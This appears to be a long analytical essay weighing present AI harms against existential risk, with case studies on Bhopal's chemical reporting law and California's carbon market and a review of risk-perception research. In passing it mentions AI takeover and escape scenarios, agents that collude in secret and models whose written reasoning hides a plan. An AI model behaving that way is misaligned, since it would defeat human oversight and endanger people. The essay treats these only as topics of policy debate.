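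Richards and colleagues' argument from limited attention holds across a wider range of extinction probabilities. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and laws written for a rogue superintelligence may be poorly suited to ordinary harms. For instance, restrictions on publishing AI models and training data might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. The group claims that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Work on known harms also uses up limited attention, however, so their claim holds only if that work also makes extinction less likely. This is plausible for research on manipulative AI but much less so for a rule on fair hiring. Richards and colleagues would still fund some research on extinction risk from AI, and object only to making it a global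 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, concedes the most to those who worry about catastrophe. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he says in an interview published on 2 November (Mills 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). But he complains that it takes all the attention from a thousand other things that are "already going to happen", such as the effect of AI on jobs and the damage it is doing to schools. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and he thinks nobody will discuss such policies if the whole conversation is about everyone dying. Some of these harms are also forecasts, so Mollick is arguing for putting likely and fairly near harms first, a looser category than documented ones.

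*AI and the falling sky* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from immediate threats, but concludes by calling for both to be taken seriously. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, while making sure they understand the existential ones.

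These critics should therefore respond differently to new evidence. A demonstration that AI agents could permanently escape human control would refute much of what Bender and Hanna say and should make Richards and colleagues raise their estimate, but Mollick could accept it and still make the same complaint. Evidence that fear of extinction makes people more interested in jobs and schools would undermine his position, and researchers can test for that with surveys and experiments.

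### Who gains from the warnings

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term *criti-hype* for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic accepts a company's inflated account of its product's power but presents that power as frightening. Seymour applies the idea to AI, arguing that a technology able to destroy humanity also looks worthy of enormous investment. Its builders can even cite the danger as a reason to continue, saying that less careful people will build it if they don't.

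People can spread criti-hype sincerely, and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Criti-hype may also cause some of the everyday harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and has made inexperienced users more likely to accept its mistakes. Critics of present harms can also be drawn to hype. In a 2024 essay, Vinsel complained that progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of the technologies already hurting people (NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*).

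If criti-hype is a good account of the AI warnings, the warnings should bring in money, or at least not scare investors away. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after two of its researchers had warned of human extinction. *The Superintelligence Racket*, published in the magazine In These Times, reports that the banks behind the sale were collecting $550 million in fees, more than for any previous stock-market debut. Investors were not scared away, but they may have ignored the warnings and bought the shares because Anthropic's products sell.

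Proponents of the regulatory-capture argument disagree about which laws AI companies want. An early article, The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, pointed out that many prominent people calling for AI regulation had ties to established AI companies, and that rivals could copy ChatGPT because almost everything needed to build it was public. Strict rules would protect the established companies from these rivals. For example, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford a licence that cost $20 million a year, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank could not. Companies with this motive would be expected to lobby for strict rules that only they can afford to meet.

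Gebru makes nearly the opposite accusation, that they are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. If she is right, we should expect them to welcome voluntary standards and resist binding ones.

The record fits Gebru's version better. The standards that the executives signed in September 2026 were voluntary, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote an AI safety bill that the state legislature had passed, using language that large technology companies favoured, according to a report quoted in The Nation (2025). OpenAI spent just under $3 million on lobbying in 2025, about 70 per cent more than in 2024. The chipmaker Nvidia spent nearly $5 million, an eightfold increase.

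Spending totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Companies would resist costly rules whether or not their products could kill everyone, so their lobbying is weak evidence about the danger. It is a reason to distrust executives who call for regulation in public while their lobbyists weaken it, but not researchers who want the rules to be binding.

Some researchers have also left jobs or risked losing money to give their warnings. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before his shares would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their shares.) Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers.

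These cases are hard to explain as a deliberate marketing campaign. The criti-hype argument still holds, because it concerns the effect of a warning, not the motive. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. This may be true, but it is difficult to test because it explains the greedy executive, the employee who resigns and the retired scientist equally well.

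The warnings have also begun to cause the companies trouble. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). In September, Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar had announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

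No company trying to sell a product would want a lawsuit or a planned bill, but these are threats rather than losses, and company leaders gave many of their warnings long before anyone sued. Now that a lawyer may quote them in court, their statements will be better evidence of what they believe.

### A warning can be profitable and true

A firm that builds flood defences gains from flood warnings, but its profits have no effect on the river. Interests matter to how far a listener should trust a warning. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, and then hears an insider say that it is:

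- If insiders would say so 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, because alarm sells, the warning carries no information and the sceptic should stay at 10 per cent.
- If they would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true but only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, because speaking out costs them their jobs, the sceptic should move to 50 per cent.

These figures are invented, but the warning doesn't make the danger less likely in either case. Someone who proves a warning is self-interested has shown only that it should be set aside, and still has to look at the other evidence.

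The same discount for self-interest applies to reassurance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google, which would benefit if governments decided that existential risk could wait. That doesn't refute the essay, just as Hubinger's salary doesn't refute his estimate. Price and Connelly recommend that institutions filter out attacks on the character and motives of people who raise an alarm, except where they bear on the credibility of the advice.

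Phillips, addressing fellow socialists, similarly writes that the plausibility of criti-hype "should not substitute for examining evidence". Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has a record of expensive hype, from cryptocurrency to the metaverse. But many of those asking for stronger precautions are independent academics or public officials. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of a systemic risk to banks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has turned from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips also argues that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics admit, even if extinction is implausible, and wants organised labour and state regulation to confront those dangers together.

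People with no financial stake in the industry can still come to believe what it says about its products. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that this has happened to Sanders and other politicians who distrust technology companies. The objection has some force against officials who repeat what companies tell them, but less against those who test the systems themselves.

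*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* gives a different reason to question the focus on hype. Calling something hype means saying that it doesn't work as advertised, but the essay argues that hardly any problem would go away if all the hype did, because the trouble lies in the political projects that AI serves. For example, face recognition that never made a mistake would spare people like Robert Williams a wrongful arrest, but it would also let a government track anyone it liked.

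## The case for tackling both together

A government that can track anyone with cameras does everyday harm to the people it watches. If the cameras also help it crush every attempt to replace it, its rule could become permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe. Researchers who want to tackle both kinds of harm together think cases like this are common. Some argue that everyday harms help cause catastrophes, and others that the same policies can prevent both.

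### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two routes to disaster. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt and usually has a single cause, such as a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Greenhouse gases build up similarly, through emissions that each seem minor.

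Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of dictatorships. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust their governments. Countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they slide into war.

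Suppose, for illustration, that a severe shock hits once a century on average, and that society has a 1 in 100 chance of never recovering from each one. The risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If fraud, unemployment and distrust raise the chance of failing to recover to 3 in 100, the yearly risk triples, even though shocks are no more common. Someone who cared only about catastrophe would then have a reason to fight fraud.

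The strength of the case for tackling both together depends on how much ordinary harms weaken society's defences, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh offers a scenario and calls for computer simulations to test the idea. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is also evidence that an interconnected world can recover from a severe shock.

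Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in Kasirzadeh's story makes matters worse, and that her society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies often push back. The Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams led Detroit to change its police rules, though only after four years. Jedlička is not entirely reassured, because resistance to AI could turn into serious social conflict.

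Other accounts of slow harm do not involve a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles in each. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms that build up through repeated daily use get less attention than catastrophes because no single event reveals them.

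Even if Kasirzadeh is right, her argument applies only to some everyday harms. She acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. A face-recognition program that works poorly for darker-skinned women is unjust even if it doesn't make civilisation more likely to collapse. An agency that funded work on everyday harms only to prevent collapse would have little reason to fix it.

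### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that people can work together even if they never agree on how everyday harms are related to catastrophe. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that thinkers from opposed traditions had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

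Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Surveillance is one of their examples. A privacy campaigner may want to restrict it because companies and governments already use it to shape people's behaviour, while a longtermist may support the same restriction for fear that one generation could use surveillance to impose its values on all later ones. They also suggest military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. They assume that policymakers listen more to a united community than to quarrelling factions, and support this with cases from the history of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

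Supporters of joint action acknowledge that when two camps agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it, the agreement can break down without warning. Suppose that both camps support outside testing of AI models, and the tester has one month. The camps will disagree as soon as somebody has to decide whether to spend it testing for discrimination or for hacking. A hasty agreement might also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

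They worry most that the parties will agree only on a phrase, such as a statement that developers should be responsible. They contrast this with a certification scheme that lists the tests a product has to pass. They write that a vague agreement would discourage people from arguing about principles and still change nothing in practice.

### Resilience

In November 2026 three researchers announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, had co-written the 2023 reply to the extinction statement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect it to transform society at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They want a broad range of defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected.

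Kapoor and Narayanan had made the case at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. A defence that depends on controlling access would fail everywhere at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train a model.

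Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

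Resilience also attracts people who start from different concerns, much as Stix and Maas hoped. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, written for philanthropists, backs it because competition between companies and states will make it increasingly hard to keep dangerous systems off the market. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* covers disrupted careers and harm to young people as well as biological risk. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that companies in American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

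Good backups can help a hospital recover from an ordinary ransomware attack, and they would also help in a much larger one. But they would do nothing for the Black patients whom a biased program passed over for extra care, because the hospital chose that program itself. Resilience also does little against the worst catastrophes. People can recover only if enough of them survive and keep control, and the opponent in the takeover Christiano describes could get around their defences. Resilience therefore works best for attacks and accidents between these extremes.

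Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience is neglected because it takes many agencies, new laws and public money, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with an order. This is also a drawback of resilience as a policy. If a government is too slow to secure its hospitals, patients will be left unprotected, even if security would have been better than restrictions.

### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

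Chemical plants are a better test of joint measures than AI, because researchers have decades of data on the plants. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Thousands of people died within days. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital.

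American unions and environmental groups had campaigned for years for a "right to know" about toxic chemicals, including those that caused cancer slowly, and the accidents gave them their chance. In December 1985 the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 to make companies report releases of chemicals with long-term effects as well as those that could kill immediately. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law in October 1986. It required local committees to plan for chemical accidents and created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that factories release in normal operation.

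The inventory required manufacturers with at least ten employees to estimate their annual releases of any of about 300 chemicals that they used above a set amount. The government published the figures, but the inventory set no limits on emissions. In 1988, just before the first reports were due, the head of the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. The economist James Hamilton found in a 1995 study that companies listed on the stock market lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the data came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed in 1997 that the 40 firms with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

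Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout that period fell by almost half. It is hard to say how much of this decline the inventory caused, because factories across the country started reporting at the same time, which left researchers without a comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the decline also came from factories that dropped below the reporting threshold and disappeared from the data, even if they still polluted. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the real decline would be a little over a quarter. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors in 2006 and found that the large drops companies reported did not always show up in the air.

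Even so, the share-price studies are fairly good evidence that publicity made some companies pollute less. This doesn't establish that it also made another Bhopal less likely, because a factory could lower the emissions it reported to the inventory in different ways. Replacing a toxic chemical with a safer one would also reduce the damage an accident could do, but fitting a filter to the chimney might leave just as much poison in the tanks.

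The plant at Institute went on storing methyl isocyanate for more than two decades. In August 2008, after Bayer had taken over the plant, an explosion near a tank of the chemical killed two workers. Bayer then cut its stocks of the chemical by 80 per cent and gave it up altogether in 2011.

Congress had dealt with severe accidents separately. In 1990 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to make plants plan for them, and thousands of plants had to submit plans that included a worst-case scenario by June 1999. Officials had meant to publish these too, until the FBI warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Congress restricted access to them that August. The inventory was created to make information public, but publicizing worst-case scenarios might have increased the danger.

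### California's carbon market

California's carbon market, which began in 2013, was meant to reduce a global harm. The state caps total greenhouse gas emissions and issues permits that companies can trade, so a refinery that finds it expensive to cut its emissions can buy permits from a cement works that finds it cheap. It makes no difference to the climate which of them cuts, because carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere. But it matters to the neighbours, because the same smokestacks release fine particles and nitrogen oxides that damage their lungs.

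Boyce and Ash (2018), in *Carbon pricing, co-pollutants, and climate policy*, explain why a carbon price could help those neighbours. It makes fossil fuels more expensive, so companies burn less of them, and poor districts with the dirtiest air could gain the most. But a company can also buy permits and keep polluting. In the market's first years, it could also meet up to 8 per cent of its obligation with *offsets*, which are credits for cuts made elsewhere, such as in another state's forests.

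Two studies of carbon trading reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) found that 52 per cent of regulated plants had higher average greenhouse gas emissions after trading began than before. Emissions of local pollutants tended to rise and fall with greenhouse gas emissions. The neighbourhoods where both increased had more poor residents and more people of colour than those where greenhouse gas emissions fell.

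In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (2023), the economists Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng estimated that the market cut emissions from the plants in their sample by 3 to 9 per cent a year between 2012 and 2017, depending on the pollutant. The gap in pollution between disadvantaged districts and others had been widening before 2013, but they found that the market then narrowed it by 6 to 10 per cent a year.

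| | Cushing and colleagues | Hernandez-Cortes and Meng |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2011–2015 | 2008–2017 |
| Comparison | Regulated plants before and after trading began | Regulated plants against smaller plants outside the market, before and after |
| Who counts as exposed | People living near a plant | People downwind, according to a model of how pollution travels |
| Power plants and refineries | Included | Excluded |

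The choice of comparison matters most. Suppose that a plant emitted 100 tonnes in 2012 and would have emitted 110 in 2015 in a growing economy, but the market held it to 104. Cushing and colleagues would record an increase of 4 tonnes, and Hernandez-Cortes and Meng a reduction of 6. Both would be right, because the first figure is the change in what the plant's neighbours breathed and the second is the market's effect. California was recovering from a recession in those years, and it also lost a large nuclear plant and much of its hydroelectric power, so gas-fired plants might well have burned more fuel even without a market.

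The choice of plants is harder to settle. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out power plants and refineries because other rules, such as requirements to buy renewable electricity, also affected those industries and would have made the market's effect harder to isolate. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* objects that these industries accounted for three-quarters of the emissions the market regulated. The five plants whose carbon emissions rose by the largest percentages were two gas-fired power plants and three refineries. All five increased at least one major local pollutant, and people of colour made up 58 to 88 per cent of those living around them. The market probably helped people living near the plants Hernandez-Cortes and Meng studied, but their estimate is little guide to how it affected people living beside a refinery.

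Neither study shows that trading moved pollution into poor districts, which many critics had feared. They also don't support the idea that a policy aimed at a global harm will reliably reduce a local one. At some of the five plants, certain local pollutants fell even as carbon emissions rose, and *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* attributes this to California's separate air-quality rules. *Environmental justice and power plant emissions in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, a study of the north-eastern states' carbon market, found that disadvantaged communities there also lived closer to power plants than other people.

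California's legislators seem to have drawn a similar lesson. When they extended the market in July 2017, they also passed a companion law that set up air monitoring and clean-up plans for the worst-affected neighbourhoods. The extension, however, barred local air-quality agencies from setting their own carbon dioxide limits for plants in the market.

### AI measures that serve both aims, and some that serve one

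Research on AI gives a rough idea of how far the two agendas overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 1,770 papers from AI ethics and 1,780 from AI safety by the risks they discussed. Although researchers in the two fields seldom work together, both raised concerns about opaque systems, unreliable tests, poor information about training data, malicious use and weak governance. One person did all the sorting from titles and abstracts, so the results are better evidence of shared topics than of shared solutions.

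Opaque systems create at least two problems, and a method that solves one might not help with the other. A rejected job applicant needs an explanation they can act on, for example, that the program misread their work history. A safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding a plan, which may require tracing the calculations inside it.

Incident reporting can serve both aims if the definition of an incident is broad enough. The EU's AI Act counts breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, alongside deaths and major disruption to infrastructure, so it can cover a discriminatory hiring program. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models mainly covers deaths, injuries, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so it would miss such a program. Experience with the Toxics Release Inventory suggests that somebody should also check the reports against independent measurements,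 and that details that would help an attacker should stay confidential.

Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, works best for everyday harms with a victim who can sue. It is weaker against disasters too large for any company to pay for. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution, charging companies extra for accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and accidents of this kind have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion instead. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $1 billion, so a court would add that to the bill. Companies would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe. However, nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, which the court would need to calculate the charge.

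People who disagree about much else support outside audits. Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing, transparency and legal protection for independent safety researchers as points on which they agree with people who favour much stronger government action, though they had not yet seen concrete federal measures. Both camps need auditors whom the company can't dismiss for reporting problems. But an auditor looking for discrimination needs records of real decisions and the people they affected, while one looking for dangerous abilities needs to test the model before release, often with its safeguards switched off.

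Other measures serve only one aim. A right to appeal automated decisions would have helped Dutch parents accused of fraud, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test. Research on whether AI agents might secretly cooperate, or whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, could help prevent a loss of control but would do little for those parents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers did almost all the work on appeals and workplace management software, while safety researchers did almost all the work on colluding agents and misleading reasoning. A programme limited to shared problems would leave out all of this work.

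### Whether a joint programme weakens both

The main objection to working on both together is that a programme that tries to please two communities may fund work that neither considers most important. Suppose that $10 million could buy either 100 units of protection against discrimination or 100 units against rogue agents, and that half the money buys half the protection. Dividing the budget equally gives each side 50 units, so a joint programme is better for both only if it delivers more than 50 units of each. Independent auditors with legal access to AI companies might achieve this, because each side would otherwise pay separately for the same access, but a general code of responsible conduct probably would not.

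A shared institution can also drift towards one side. The UK's AI Security Institute has drifted towards catastrophic risks, although it still lists fraud and fake intimate images among the harms already emerging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one community may mention the other's concerns to deflect criticism, without changing its own work. For example, a company could publish a long report on rogue AI with one paragraph on discrimination and say it had dealt with both.

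Kasirzadeh's proposals would limit the damage. She wants central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear arms control, and a network of specialised bodies to watch for smaller harms that build up in particular sectors. The central and specialised bodies would share information but have different jobs. The American chemical law of 1986 similarly set separate duties for emergency planning and routine reporting, so a factory could not offer a good evacuation plan in place of its emissions figures.

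## What decides which risks a community emphasises

Evidence about the size of each danger probably explains only part of why AI ethics and AI safety researchers concentrate on different problems. Social scientists have three main explanations for the rest. Groups may pick dangers that suit how they are organised, some dangers may frighten people out of proportion to the deaths they cause, and researchers may study what they were trained to study or what their funders and clients reward.

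### Dangers that hold a group together

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas, an anthropologist, and Wildavsky, a political scientist, described a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern. Douglas and Wildavsky thought Americans were just as selective, and tried to explain why so many had begun campaigning against pollution.

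According to *cultural theory*, a group picks dangers that help it stay together. The philosopher Ian Hacking explained the reasoning in a 1982 review for The New York Review of Books. A voluntary campaign group with no ranks or wages has little hold over its members. They are more likely to stay if they see themselves as good people facing a corrupt world outside, and a threat of "global, irreversible damage" supports that view. An organisation with ranks and rules has other ways to keep its members, and worries more about disorder. When the Sierra Club, an old American conservation group, expanded rapidly, members who feared for its character won a vote, and its leader left to found Friends of the Earth. The new group was officially egalitarian and fought pollution, while the Sierra Club continued to organise hikes and protect wilderness.

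Later cultural theorists sorted people into four worldviews:

- *Egalitarians* distrust concentrated power and should worry most about nuclear power and environmental damage.
- *Hierarchists* trust experts and officials and should worry most about crime and other threats to social order.
- *Individualists* dislike interference with trade and personal choice and should play down environmental threats.
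- *Fatalists* feel that events are beyond their control. The theory makes few predictions about which risks they will fear.

The theory is hard to apply to AI. It predicts that egalitarians will fear both large, secretive companies and irreversible global disasters, but not which they will put first. Some of the best-known warnings of extinction have also come from employees of large companies, not from small campaign groups.

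### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues began asking people to rate dozens of hazards on numerical scales, a method they called *psychometric*. Experts' ratings of risk mostly followed the expected number of deaths. Laypeople also cared whether they had a choice about the risk, whether it could kill many people at once and whether the harm would appear only later. Slovic's team reduced 18 such characteristics to three: how much dread a hazard inspires, how unfamiliar it is and how many people it exposes. Nuclear power scored high on dread and unfamiliarity and people thought it very risky, while cars scored low on both and few people wanted stricter rules for them.

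In *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) found a similar pattern among 131 residents of Norwich, England. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave nuclear power an average of 4.1 for riskiness, the highest of 13 hazards, but only 2.4 for the number of people it kills each year. Driving averaged 3.5 for riskiness and 3.7 for deaths.

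Dread can also last for generations. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, traced opposition to nuclear waste sites to frightening images dating from the discovery of radioactivity, which nuclear weapons later made real.

If dread works this way, a risk community that needs public support will get a stronger response by talking about unfamiliar disasters than about familiar accidents. This doesn't settle whether the accidents then get less attention. But Slovic's experts rated risk largely by deaths, so his research is a better guide to how the public will respond than to what the community's members believe.

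### Training and money

According to the organisational explanation, the simplest of the three, people emphasise problems that they have the skills to study, can get funding for and can publish on. If this is right, we would expect researchers to often change their emphasis when they change employers, and harms to people with no money to get little attention.

Scientists' training seems to affect how they judge risk, or at least to correlate with it. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste, and found that life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. But students who already distrusted nuclear power may have been less likely to choose physics, so the survey doesn't prove that training caused the difference.

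Hacking found that some funding in the young profession of risk analysis came from organisations with a stake in its conclusions. Chauncey Starr, who wrote the profession's founding paper in 1969, was vice-chairman of an electricity research institute financed by utility companies. *Acceptable Risk*, a report that Fischhoff and Slovic co-wrote, received money from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission through the nuclear division of Union Carbide. Hacking nevertheless considered the report an independent assessment.

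### How well worldviews and dread predict people's judgments

Marris and colleagues tested cultural theory and the psychometric approach on the same Norwich residents. The residents rated the 13 hazards, which ranged from sunbathing to war, on nine of Slovic's characteristics and said how far they agreed with statements typical of each worldview. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in risk ratings each set of answers accounted for. For every hazard except war, the nine characteristics accounted for at least 14 per cent of the variation, and at most 50 per cent. Worldviews never accounted for more than 14 per cent.

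This comparison is a little unfair to cultural theory. Asking people whether they dread a hazard is close to asking how risky they think it is, whereas the statements about worldviews did not mention risk, health, technology or the environment. Worldviews also predicted fairly well which hazards would worry which people. Marris and colleagues drew 25 predictions from the theory, and 18 came true. Egalitarians, for example, were more worried about nuclear power, and hierarchists about mugging. However, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it held for any one of five definitions of risk, which made success easier. For four predictions, the relationship was the opposite of the one expected. The theory predicted that individualists would fear war because it disrupts trade, for example, but they were less worried about it than other people.

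Slovic's early results had looked stronger partly because his team averaged everyone's ratings before comparing hazards. When Marris and colleagues averaged residents' ratings in Norwich, the hazards rated more unfair were also rated more unacceptable, with a correlation of 0.78. But when they compared individuals' ratings, people who found a hazard unfair were reliably more likely to find it unacceptable for only four of the 13 hazards. The correlation between averages therefore doesn't establish that people reject a risk because they think it unfair.

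Later estimates mostly favour the psychometric approach, though by a smaller margin than the best Norwich figures. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) estimated that it explained around 20 per cent of the variation between individuals, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for cultural theory. He found that it explained considerably more if researchers also asked whether a hazard seemed unnatural. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives a figure of perhaps 15 per cent for people's wish to see a risk reduced. That wish may matter more to campaigners than how risky people think something is. However, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concluded that the usual psychometric factors explain individual judgments better than researchers had thought.

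The evidence for this approach is weaker for global threats. For *Credible Threat* (2020), Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues asked 3,203 Americans in April 2020 about either climate change or the new coronavirus. They found no clear set of factors when they analysed how the answers grouped without using a model chosen in advance. Of the models they took from earlier research, only Slovic's, which combines dread with how well people know a risk, came close to an acceptable fit.

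The best evidence on cultural theory comes from *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014), which pooled studies of 15,660 people. Perceived environmental risk correlated with egalitarian views at 0.25, hierarchist views at −0.18 and individualist views at −0.17, and essentially not at all with fatalism. Egalitarianism therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in perceived risk (the square of the correlation), and hierarchism and individualism for about 3 per cent each. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris likewise found that worldviews accounted for at most 6 per cent in a representative French sample of 1,022 people.

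These effects are small, but more obvious explanations can explain even less. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (2016) found that values, worldviews and politics predicted belief in climate change better than education or experience of extreme weather did.

Most of these surveys questioned individuals, whereas Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about groups. Marris and colleagues therefore also interviewed 23 adult volunteers with the Scouts and 28 members of the Greenhouse, a Norwich network of radical environmentalists. The two groups differed significantly on nine of the 13 hazards. The environmentalists worried more about nuclear power, the ozone layer and driving, while the Scout volunteers worried more about mugging and accidents at home. The 19 people in a third group, who were starting businesses, were expected to be individualists but had no distinctive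 worldview.

The Greenhouse is the closest example in these studies to a risk community, and its members had the fears that cultural theory predicts. But the interviews can't show whether the group taught its members to fear nuclear power or attracted people who already feared it.

### Whose hacking cases get reported

On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, reported that spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. The lab was highly confident that the spyware's operator had links to the Saudi government. Abdulaziz had been planning a social media campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October.

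Most public knowledge of targeted hacking comes from companies that sell protection against it. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Companies published 629 of them, and independent research centres published 71. Of the company reports, 82 (13 per cent) discussed a threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and non-profits, and 22 (3.5 per cent) made it their main subject. Eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society.

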